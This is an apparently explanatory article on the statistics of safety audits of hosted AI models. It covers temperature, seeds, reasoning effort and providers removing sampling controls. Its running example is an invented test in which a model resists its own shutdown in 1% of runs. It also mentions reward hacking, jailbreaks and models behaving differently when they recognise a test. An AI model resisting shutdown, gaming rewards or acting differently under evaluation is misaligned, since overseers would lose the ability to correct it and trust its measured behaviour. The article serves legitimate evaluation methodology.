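# Sampling control and output nondeterminism in statistical audits of hosted AI models

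## How the rate of a rare behaviour is measured on a hosted model

A statistical audit estimates how often an AI model does something unwanted, such as deceiving a user or resisting shutdown, by running the model many times on test scenarios and counting how often it happens. People outside the company that built the model now do a good deal of this work. They test a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. They can only send requests to an endpoint, which is an address and a model name, and have no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies increasingly cite these outside tests as evidence that a model is safe to release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should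 also give evaluators "appropriate" access.

An audit measures a rate, which is the probability that a run shows the behaviour under stated conditions. A run is one complete trial, from the first prompt to the scored outcome. The rate is a probability because the same prompt can lead to different text each time. Most of that variation enters at one known step.

### How a model produces text

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters of English according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious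 Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on everything before it. An unlikely token early on therefore changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge in the first sentence and end in opposite outcomes.

Temperature is the number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability p_i of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z_i/T). Written out in full:

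p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lowering T shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and raising it does the opposite. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the draw becomes deterministic. As an example, a toy vocabulary might have three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 5, 3 and 0, where C begins the kind of sentence an auditor is looking for.

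| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 98.2% | 87.6% | 69.0% |
| B | 3 | 1.8% | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| C | 0 | 0.0045% | 0.59% | 5.7% |

Halving the temperature makes C more than a hundred times rarer, and doubling it makes C almost ten times more common. The probabilities of likely tokens change by much smaller factors, so temperature matters a great deal in studies of rare outputs.

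A higher temperature can raise or lower the rate of a bad behaviour, since a behaviour usually depends on many tokens and has many possible wordings. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled the same safety prompts repeatedly at several temperatures. On one set of prompts, the failure rate of Gemma 3N, a small open-weight model, rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at temperature 1. On another set, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of the GPT-OSS failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, which Broadwater counted as failure.

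Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95 and T = 1 in the toy example, A and B together cover 99.4%, so C is excluded and will never appear, however many runs are made. A seed is the starting number for the random number generator used in the draw, and it makes the sequence of draws repeatable. Some interfaces return token probabilities as "logprobs", the logarithms of the p_i, for the tokens in the output and sometimes for a few of the most likely alternatives.

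### From runs to a rate

The running example is a self-preservation test. The model acts as an office assistant with access to e-mail and files, finds a message saying that engineers will shut it down that evening, and has the means to interfere. The auditor runs this scenario n = 300 times and scores each transcript 1 if the model tried to prevent the shutdown and 0 if it did not. Three transcripts score 1, so the number of positives is k = 3 and the estimated rate is k/n = 3/300, or 1%.

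The example is invented, but its size is realistic. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Anthropic that automates tests of this sort. Its self-preservation benchmark used three suites of 100 runs for each of 16 models. An auditor model writes the scenarios and then plays the user and the tools. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The tool counts a score of 7 or more as a positive, and *Bloom* calls the share of positives the elicitation rate.

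The scoring rule can affect the measured rate more than the model's behaviour does. Broadwater applied three definitions of failure to the same 9,000 outputs of GPT-OSS-20B. The rate was 1.3% when only harmful text counted, 1.7% when other answers that should have been refusals were included, and 7.8% when gibberish was included as well. The judge's errors also matter when the behaviour is rare. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent transcripts would report about three positives in 300 runs from a model that never resisted shutdown. Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of their preferred judge, Claude Opus 4.1, with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86. This is good agreement, but 40 transcripts are too few to show whether the judge's false-positive rate is nearer 0.1% or 2%.

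The usual statistical model for a count like this is the binomial. If each run has probability p of a positive, the chance of exactly k positives in n runs is

P(k) = C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k runs out of n. Under this model the estimate k/n is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the audit it averages out to the true p. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on how readily models reproduce their training text, notes the same property of estimates from independent samples, and also that they are expensive to obtain for the probabilities it studies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of the expense: a direct count on one version of a fine-tuned model turned up 8 failures in 100,000 runs.

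An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose the true rate in the running example is 1%. An auditor who makes 300 runs has a 23% chance of seeing exactly three positives, a 5% chance of seeing none and an 8% chance of seeing six or more. Two auditors could therefore report 0% and 2% for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

The binomial model requires runs to be independent, so that a positive in one run carries no information about the next, and to all have the same probability of a positive. An auditor who holds the weights can come close to meeting both conditions by keeping the model and its settings fixed and supplying fresh random numbers for every run. With a hosted model, the auditor mostly has to assume that they hold. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and says that shared model state, temporary effects in the serving system and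 rate limiting could make outputs resemble one another. Error bars calculated by assuming independence would then be too narrow. The probability of a positive may also differ between runs, for instance if the provider changes the model halfway through the audit.

Auditors normally attach a 95% confidence interval to the estimate. For 3 positives in 300 runs, the exact binomial method gives an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. The 95% describes the method. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, use the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, which says that if one calculates such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average will contain the true value. It is therefore wrong to read this interval as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 0.2% and 2.9%. The mistake is common, and *Inferences of p-values,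 statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found misreadings of this kind even among people with advanced statistical training.

The condition "in valid applications" is probably the bigger worry for audits of hosted models. Greenland and colleagues stress that the assumptions behind an interval are often easy to write down and hard to satisfy or verify. If the runs depend on one another, or the rate drifts during the audit, 95% intervals may contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time, and a reader cannot tell this from the interval itself.

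### One prompt, many prompts and real use

People use the word "rate" for three different quantities, and it is easy to measure one of them and report it as another.

The narrowest rate is the one for a single prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that an output sampled from a fixed query x shows the behaviour the elicitation probability, written here as p(x). They found that many queries have a nonzero elicitation probability below 1%, even jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that the model refuses on most attempts. The 300 runs in the running example give an estimate of p(x) for one shutdown scenario. If the auditor rewords the shutdown e-mail, it becomes a new x, and its rate may be quite different.

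A broader quantity is the average of p(x) over a population of prompts, such as all plausible shutdown scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as draws from an unseen "super-population". *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and the two need different uncertainty intervals.

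A variant of the running example shows how much those intervals can differ. Suppose the 300 runs had consisted of 100 scenarios with three runs each, and all three positives came from a single scenario in which the model always resists, while it never resists in the other 99. The estimate is still 1%, and it is exact for these 100 scenarios, since a repeat of the audit would give 3 in 300 again. But as an estimate for the population that the scenarios came from, it has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the estimate itself, because only one of the 100 sampled scenarios produced any positives.

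When n prompts are newly drawn from the population and each is run once, the variance of k/n is m(1 − m)/n, where m is the population average of p(x). If the prompts are a fixed set, the variance is (m(1 − m) − V)/n, where m is now the average over that set and V is the variance of p(x) across its prompts. NIST accordingly finds that the usual simple method gives valid intervals for the wider population and needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. Neither formula accounts for the dependence between runs that arises when each prompt is run several times.

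The rate in deployment also differs because real users decide which prompts arrive and how often. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear in deployment because, as Jones and colleagues point out, test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. They give the chance of at least one bad output from n queries, each sampled once, as 1 − Π(1 − p(x_i)), where p(x_i) is the chance that query x_i produces a bad output. If that chance were one in a million for every query, a million queries would have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, and an audit of 300 runs would almost certainly miss it.

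In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI give reasons why ordinary safety tests reveal little about this rate. The tests cover too few uses, they rely on prompts chosen to provoke failures, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. The researchers instead took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in those replies. Across 60 comparisons, forecasts and rates after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Individual forecasts could still be badly wrong. For "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the rate after release was 35.2.

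Even that higher figure is only 0.035%, so 300 turns of ordinary traffic would contain no cases about 90% of the time. Outsiders don't have the provider's conversation logs, but Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker forecasts that were still informative. The 1% in the running example is a poor guide to deployment because it leaves out how often an assistant in real use reads about its own shutdown and has the means to stop it. An auditor may have good reason to test such an unusual situation, but the result is a rate for that situation only.

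### What an outside auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how much of the system it exposes. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal activations and retrain the model. Grey-box access lies in between, and they count even access to token probabilities as grey-box. They add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documents, training data and details of deployment.

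Most outside audits of proprietary models are black-box. The auditor sees only the prompt, the reply, the model's name and sometimes its reasoning. As Casper and colleagues note, the auditor cannot observe input or output filters separately from the model, so a refusal may come from either. The auditor also cannot see the serving configuration, which is the hardware, software, numerical precision and routing the provider uses to run the model. OpenAI's guide describes a partial exception, a "system_fingerprint" in the response that changes when the company changes the configuration.

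An auditor without access to token probabilities has to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour by sampling responses and counting how often it occurs. With token probabilities, Jones and colleagues could compute the chance of one specific harmful answer in a single pass through the model, where sampling would have taken a great many runs. Charnock and colleagues explain that providers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

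Counting works best when the auditor controls the temperature and the seed and the model's arithmetic is stable, but an auditor of a hosted model can lose any of these. If the provider fixes the temperature, the auditor has to measure the rate at that setting and cannot repeat an earlier audit that used a different one. Without a working seed, the auditor cannot replay the three positive runs to see what set them off. Less obviously, the arithmetic can vary because the provider's servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the scores z_i slightly. Identical requests may therefore produce different text even when the draw is no longer random.

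Rate limits can also reduce the number of runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on the public version of a model may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. If a limit cut the running example from 300 runs to 100, a model with a true rate of 1% would produce no positives 37% of the time, compared with 5% of the time with 300 runs.

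## Fixed temperature and the removal of sampling parameters

An auditor sets a hosted model's temperature by including a number in each request. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still lists a range from 0 to 2 and a default of 1. It adds that parameter support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have mostly removed this control from their newest reasoning models, but they differ in how they handle requests that still include a temperature.

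### What the providers accept

With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic began returning an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. (Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens.) As of August 2026, the same rule applied to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Current versions of Anthropic's Python library no longer define these parameters, so a script that sets them fails before it sends a request.

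As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave out temperature, top-p and any request for token probabilities unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none"; Astra's levels run from "low" to "max", according to its model page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so an auditor can vary their temperature, but only with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 worked the same way, according to a table that developers compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI is also retiring many of the older models that accept a temperature.

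Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lists further settings that reasoning models do not support. One is logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's score. An auditor could use it to forbid a word or make it more likely. The list also includes token probabilities, which some estimators require.

Google began ignoring custom sampling parameters on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for general use, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. These models still answer requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k, but the settings have no effect. The same is true of Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google says that the change applies to all future Gemini models and that later generations will return an error instead.

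| Models | A request with a custom temperature | Can an auditor still vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Claude Sonnet 5 | Returns an error | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported at every effort level | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works at effort "none" | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | Succeeds, but has no effect | No |

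None of this applies to open-weight models that auditors run on their own hardware, where they control the sampling themselves.

Anthropic and Google have also stopped accepting prefill on these models. With prefill, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues. In the shutdown test, an auditor could have started the answer with "I need to stop this shutdown" and counted how often the model went on to try. This measures how likely the behaviour is after a rare first step, without requiring hundreds of runs for that step to occur by chance. Prefill was always an imperfect tool for reasoning models, because the opening words replace whatever the model would have concluded from its own thinking.

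The companies say little about their reasons. Anthropic recommends prompting to guide the model, and reminds developers who relied on temperature 0 for determinism that it "never guaranteed identical outputs". Google suggests that developers who want more determinism write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text before a conversation. This may be good advice for product developers, but it is of little use to an auditor, because a new instruction changes the prompt, and the auditor would then be measuring the new prompt's rate instead of the original's.

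### Parameters that disappear without an error

An auditor at least finds out when a provider rejects a request. It is worse if software removes the temperature setting and the request still succeeds, because the auditor may not notice.

Auditors who test several companies' models may send their requests through an intermediary that offers one interface to all of them. OpenRouter, one such intermediary, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on requests to Claude Opus 4.7, and the request still succeeds, whereas the same request sent directly to Anthropic would fail. With another intermediary, LiteLLM, versions that did not yet recognise GPT-6 Astra passed the temperature on to OpenAI, which rejected the request.

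A careful auditor can then publish a false report. Suppose an auditor writes one script for ten models, sets the temperature to 0 throughout, and reports that setting in the methods section. The setting takes effect on the seven older models, but the three newer ones run at their default temperature, where rare outputs still occur. If the newer models resist shutdown in 1% of runs and the older ones never do, the report will seem to show that newer models are more dangerous, although the whole difference could come from the temperature.

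Code that controls the temperature of one model can also stop doing so on a newer one. Google's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* ("Content generation parameters") includes sample code that sends Gemini 3.5 Flash a temperature of 0. An auditor who copied it and later changed only the model's name to Gemini 3.6 Flash would get answers at the default temperature, with no warning.

Auditors can quickly check whether setting the temperature to 0 has any effect by repeating a prompt whose answer varies at the default temperature, such as a request to name a random animal. If the most common answer comes up 70% of the time at the default, twenty requests at that temperature would all give the same animal less than 0.1% of the time. With a working temperature of 0, nearly all the answers should be the same. A mixture of animals when the temperature is set to 0 is therefore strong evidence that the setting had no effect.

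Saving the complete response also helps. Microsoft's sample responses from GPT-5, for example, list a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and the effort level alongside the text. The repeated prompt is better evidence than these reported settings, since an intermediary could copy the requested value into its reply.

### How temperature changes a rare rate

When the model has only two options, the effect of temperature has a simple form. The softmax formula gives the ratio of their probabilities, or the odds, as exp((z_1 − z_2)/T). At T = 1 this is exp(z_1 − z_2), so

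odds at temperature T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

If the model resists shutdown with probability 1% at T = 1, the odds are 1 to 99. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, the odds become 1 to 9,801, and the probability falls to about 0.01%. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, the odds are about 1 to 10, and the probability rises to 9.1%. For an audit of 300 runs, the differences are large:

| Temperature | Probability of resisting | Expected positives in 300 runs | Chance of no positives |
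|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 1 | 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 13 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 27 | under 0.001% |

But resisting a shutdown takes more than one choice. The model has to read the e-mail, think about it, decide to interfere and write the commands, which could take hundreds of tokens. The software rescales the probabilities separately at every token, so the overall effect of temperature depends on how the behaviour is spread over those tokens. The next table compares four invented behaviours, all with a rate of about 1% at T = 1.

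| How the behaviour arises | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-way choice | 0.010% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Two choices in a row, each 10% likely | 0.015% | 1% | 6.3% |
| Any one of 50 choices, each 0.02% likely | 0.0002% | 1% | 50% |
| One opening word at 1%, against 990 harmless ones at 0.1% each | 9.2% | 1% | 0.3% |

In the third row, the model has 50 separate opportunities to go wrong. Doubling the temperature raises the probability of an error at each one from 0.02% to about 1.4%, so the probability of at least one error across all 50 is about 50%.

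The last row shows the opposite effect. The model has one standard way of starting to resist and 990 different ways of continuing its work. No single harmless opening is as likely as the harmful one, so a lower temperature favours the harmful one. At T = 0 the model would resist in every run, even though it behaves well 99% of the time at T = 1. Real behaviour is more complicated than these examples because each choice changes the probabilities of those that follow. But in Broadwater's experiments, the two models' failure rates moved in opposite directions as the temperature rose, which suggests that both patterns occur in practice.

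A reasoning model may sample thousands of thinking tokens before its first visible word, so no general formula can convert a rate measured at one temperature into the rate at another. An auditor has to measure both rates, which is impossible when the temperature is fixed.

### Refusals at four temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much temperature and seed affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen ran 876 requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench on each of four small open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" at a given temperature if a model's five responses to it do not all have the same label.

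| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The average flip rate more than doubled between temperature 0 and temperature 1. Llama's rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen 3's was already 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and hardly changed at temperatures above 0.3.

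A flip means only that a prompt's labels disagreed across runs, in whichever direction, so these figures are not failure rates. Flips also become more common as the number of runs grows. A prompt with a 5% chance of an unusual label will flip in about 23% of five-run sets and in more than 99% of hundred-run sets. Full compliance with harmful requests was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, where flips were most common. Larsen suspects that samples at higher temperatures were less coherent and often failed to engage with the request.

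The flip rate also depends on how responses are labelled. When Larsen pooled all 20 runs of each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average. Treating partial compliance as refusal cut this to 11.4%, and treating it as full compliance cut it to 17.8%. Much of the instability therefore involved partial compliance.

Some of the noise came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts at temperature 0, yet the judge assigned mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama, it did so for 1 of 643. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the noise. An auditor could once have reduced this noise by setting the judge's temperature to 0, but this is not possible with judges from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards. The remaining option is to score each transcript several times and report how often the scores disagree, which makes every run more expensive.

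Larsen also tested how well a single run predicted the majority label of the five runs for the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are probably slightly too high, since the single run was one of the five. An auditor limited to temperature 1 should still expect one run per prompt to be noticeably less reliable than at temperature 0.

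How far this applies to hosted reasoning models is uncertain. The four models tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen cautions that larger or closed models may be more or less stable. The requests were also direct demands for harmful content, which is quite different from an agent discovering its own shutdown notice. The experiment is good evidence that temperature can affect a safety result, but its percentages are not a sound basis for correcting an audit of Claude or GPT-6.

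### Measuring only at the default

Auditors lose little from a fixed temperature when they are estimating how often a behavior occurs in deployment, because users get the same default. An audit of Claude Opus 5 at temperature 0, if it were possible, would describe a setting that no customer can choose. The fixed default also prevents an auditor from trying several temperatures and publishing only the most alarming result, and it removes one reason two audits of the same model might differ.

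But an audit may also aim to find out what kind of behaviour a 1% rate represents. The model may resist shutdown only after sampling an unlikely token, as in the first three rows of the table of invented behaviours, or resisting may be its single most likely response, as in the last row. All four rows have the same rate at the default temperature, but at T = 0.5 the rate would nearly vanish in the first three and rise to 9% in the last. The difference could matter for safety, because a developer might fix the first kind of behaviour by filtering out unlikely tokens, which would not prevent the model from giving its most likely response.

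A fixed temperature can also make comparisons with older results misleading. Suppose an auditor measured a rate of 0.14% on last year's model at T = 0.7 and measures 1% on this year's model, which is fixed at T = 1. Under the two-way rule, a model with a 0.14% rate at T = 0.7 has a 1% rate at T = 1, so the temperature change alone would account for the sevenfold difference. The auditor could rerun the old model at T = 1 if the provider still offers it, but cannot run the new one at T = 0.7.

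Third, auditors lose a way of finding rare events. In the two-way example, an auditor needs 299 runs at T = 1 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of resistance, but only 32 at T = 2. For the reasons above, the rate at T = 2 would be a poor guide to the rate at T = 1, and samples at very high temperatures may be gibberish. But the auditor could read the examples and get ideas about which scenarios deserve more runs at the default temperature. Prefill served a similar purpose. Without either, the auditor has to change the scenario to make the behaviour more frequent, which also changes what the audit measures.

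A fixed temperature is therefore a limited problem for estimating one rate for one current model, but a much larger one for establishing a trend across model generations or explaining why the behaviour occurs.

### Reasoning effort as an experimental variable

The argument that an audit measures what users get is even weaker for reasoning effort, because users choose the effort level. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", with "high" as the default on Anthropic's interface. Developers who want cheap, fast answers will pick a lower one, so the deployment rate is an average over the levels in use, and an audit at a single level measures only part of it.

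The effort setting is likely to affect the results of the shutdown test. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 limits its work to what the user requested at low and medium effort, and that it uses tools substantially more at high and xhigh effort in search and coding tasks. Interfering with a shutdown requires going beyond instructions and using tools, so higher effort could raise the rate of interference. It could also lower the rate if more thinking leads the model to recognise that it is being tested or to decide against interfering.

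Opus 5 also uses adaptive thinking by default, adjusting the amount of thinking to the request, so the amount can vary from run to run at the same effort level. The amount varies in OpenAI's models too. Microsoft's sample responses for GPT-5 at medium effort contain 1,792 reasoning tokens for a question about building software and 192 for one about the area of a circle. When a provider returns this count, the auditor can report it along with the effort level.

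Defaults differ between models, so relying on them can spoil a comparison. A request that does not mention thinking runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with adaptive thinking on Opus 5. An auditor who changes only the model's name therefore also changes the thinking setting, and cannot tell which change moved the rate. Microsoft warns that GPT-5.1 defaults to effort "none", so code written for earlier reasoning models may stop producing any reasoning after the upgrade. Gemini 3.6 Flash defaults to "medium" and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to "minimal". Google says the "minimal" level does not exist on Gemini 4 models, so an auditor cannot repeat that condition on them.

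Turning thinking off on Opus 5 only partly restores the older arrangement. Anthropic allows this at "high" effort or below and warns that the model may then occasionally write its tool calls as plain text. In the shutdown test, a scorer that looks only for executed commands would give such a run a 0, even if the text contained a command to disable the shutdown script. An auditor comparing runs with and without thinking would need to check for plain-text tool calls, or they could mistake a scoring flaw for an effect of reasoning.

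Using the same effort label on two models does not keep the amount of thinking constant. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the levels again. On Claude, the limit on output length covers both the thinking and the answer. If the limit is too low, the model may run out of tokens before it acts, and a run that would have been positive counts as a 0.

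Intermediaries can alter the reasoning effort as well as the temperature. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate "verbosity" setting did work. Vercel's gateway, which also connects to several providers, keeps "low" as "low" on Gemini 3 models but translates every other effort level, including "minimal", to "high", unless the developer uses Google's own setting. An auditor who compared "low", "medium" and "high" through that gateway would be running the last two at the same effort level.

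With GPT-6, OpenAI now lets developers change the effort level in the middle of a conversation, which is sensible for a product that alternates between easy and difficult steps. A single effort level may therefore not fully describe an audit run, so the auditor should either hold the level constant or record each change.

Testing every level takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. If the auditor in the running example spread 300 runs evenly over the five levels of Opus 5, each level would get 60, and a level with a true rate of 1% would show no positives 55% of the time. The auditor would learn almost nothing about differences between levels. Most audits would do better to use the majority of their runs on the default level, set explicitly in the request, and to test a second level only when enough runs remain to detect a difference worth reporting.

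## Seeds that do not guarantee a repeat

An auditor who sends the same request twice with a working seed should get the same transcript, even at a fixed temperature. OpenAI has deprecated its seed parameter, Google promises only a best effort, and Anthropic ignores seeds sent through OpenAI's software library. How much these limits matter depends on what the auditor wanted the seed for.

### How a seed repeats a draw

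A random number generator is a fixed procedure that always turns the same seed into the same long sequence of random-looking numbers. In the simplest kind of sampler, each number lies between 0 and 1, and the sampler uses one number per token:

1. The sampler lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. For the toy vocabulary at T = 1, token A covers 0 to 0.8756, B covers 0.8756 to 0.9941, and C covers the rest.
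2. It takes the next number in the sequence.
3. It outputs the token whose stretch of the line contains that number.

A fixed seed repeats a text only if the probabilities are the same each time. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.8750, and the model selects token A for any number below A's probability and token B for numbers just above it. If the probability of A drops from 87.56% to 87.46%, the same number selects B instead of A, and the rest of the answer can change too. Such small shifts occur between identical requests to hosted models because of how servers batch requests.

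The generator and the sampling method must also be the same. The software developer Schmalbach points out that a seed has meaning only within one implementation, so seed 42 at one provider is unrelated to seed 42 at another. For example, some samplers use one random number per token, while others use one for every entry in the vocabulary.

Finally, the request must receive the random numbers in the same order. If a server uses one generator for several customers, another customer's request may take the number the auditor's request would have received. Auditors who run the software themselves can avoid this by giving each request its own generator.

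### OpenAI's seed from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI introduced its seed parameter on 6 November 2023 for one version of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". Each reply came with a system_fingerprint, and a change in the fingerprint meant that an old seed might no longer produce the same reply. OpenAI expected to update the infrastructure's numerical settings a few times a year. It also warned of a "small chance" that replies would differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched.

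In the guide's own demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, using seed 123 and temperature 0. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two were identical, and the four different texts ranged from 72 to 113 tokens. Five earlier replies without a seed had varied more, but those requests ran at temperature 0.7. OpenAI credited the seed with the improvement, although lowering the temperature to 0 would have made the replies more alike anyway, and at temperature 0 there is no random draw for a seed to control. The demonstration therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the seed worked.

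The matching fingerprints in the two sets of replies also cast some doubt on the fingerprint itself. According to the guide, it changes whenever a developer changes the request parameters, but the two sets used different seeds and temperatures.

Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* makes a fairer comparison, keeping the temperature at 0.7 throughout. Microsoft asked GPT-4o for the first 50 tokens of a story about how the universe began. Three requests without a seed gave three different stories. With seed 42, two stories were identical, and the third matched them for 19 words and then diverged. The seed almost certainly had an effect, since two unrelated draws would rarely agree for 50 tokens at that temperature. But it still failed to reproduce the text in one of three attempts, even though the text was very short.

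Microsoft warns that variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that requests with a higher output limit are generally less deterministic. This is expected, because each additional token is another opportunity to diverge. If the chance of divergence were 0.1% per token, a 50-token answer would repeat exactly 95% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37%, and a 10,000-token answer less than 0.01%.

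By November 2026, OpenAI had marked the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated in its API reference. It had also announced shutdown dates of 28 September and 23 October 2026 for the two models that first supported them. An auditor who recorded seeds in 2023 therefore has no model left on OpenAI's service to replay them on.

OpenAI recommends its newer interface, the Responses API, for new projects. Its reference page, *Create a model response*, lists no seed parameter and no fingerprint in the reply. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked what to use instead. Another user suggested setting top-p to one in a million, so that only the most likely token can appear. This makes outputs more repeatable by removing the random draw, but an auditor would no longer be measuring the rate at the default settings. OpenAI's newest reasoning models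 also do not accept top-p.

### Seeds at other providers

Auditors often use OpenAI's software library to test other companies' models, because one script then works for all of them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that Claude can receive requests through this library, but that Anthropic ignores the seed and always leaves the fingerprint empty. A request with a seed succeeds without a warning, but a temperature below 1 causes an error on Claude 4.7 and later models. An auditor might therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that any setting that causes no error has taken effect.

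Google accepts a seed, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to give the same response. The default is a random seed. Google does not list the seed among the parameters that its latest general-use Gemini models no longer support, so it may still be supported, unlike temperature. Continued support would be only weak evidence that the seed works well. In *The Gemini API is exhibiting non-deterministic behavior for the gemini-2.5-pro model*, a developer reported different outputs from identical requests with seed 42 and temperature 0.1. The developer called this a violation of the interface's "core contract", but Google had never promised identical outputs.

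Some smaller providers promise more. The model developer Cohere says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, though updates to the model may invalidate the seed. The cloud company Scaleway says that identical requests with the same seed and temperature will generate the same response. An auditor should test such a promise before relying on it, ideally with a few long requests at the default temperature. If repeated requests with one seed give the same 500-token answer and requests without a seed do not, the seed is working, at least for answers of that length on that day.

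### Replaying an alarming transcript

In the running example, three of the 300 runs ended with the model resisting shutdown. If the auditor could replay one, they could show it to a sceptical provider and rule out a glitch in the test software. But a replay requires a working seed for the tested model, as well as the same auditor-model messages and tool results across the run's many requests. Even a new timestamp on the shutdown e-mail changes the prompt and therefore the model's output probabilities.

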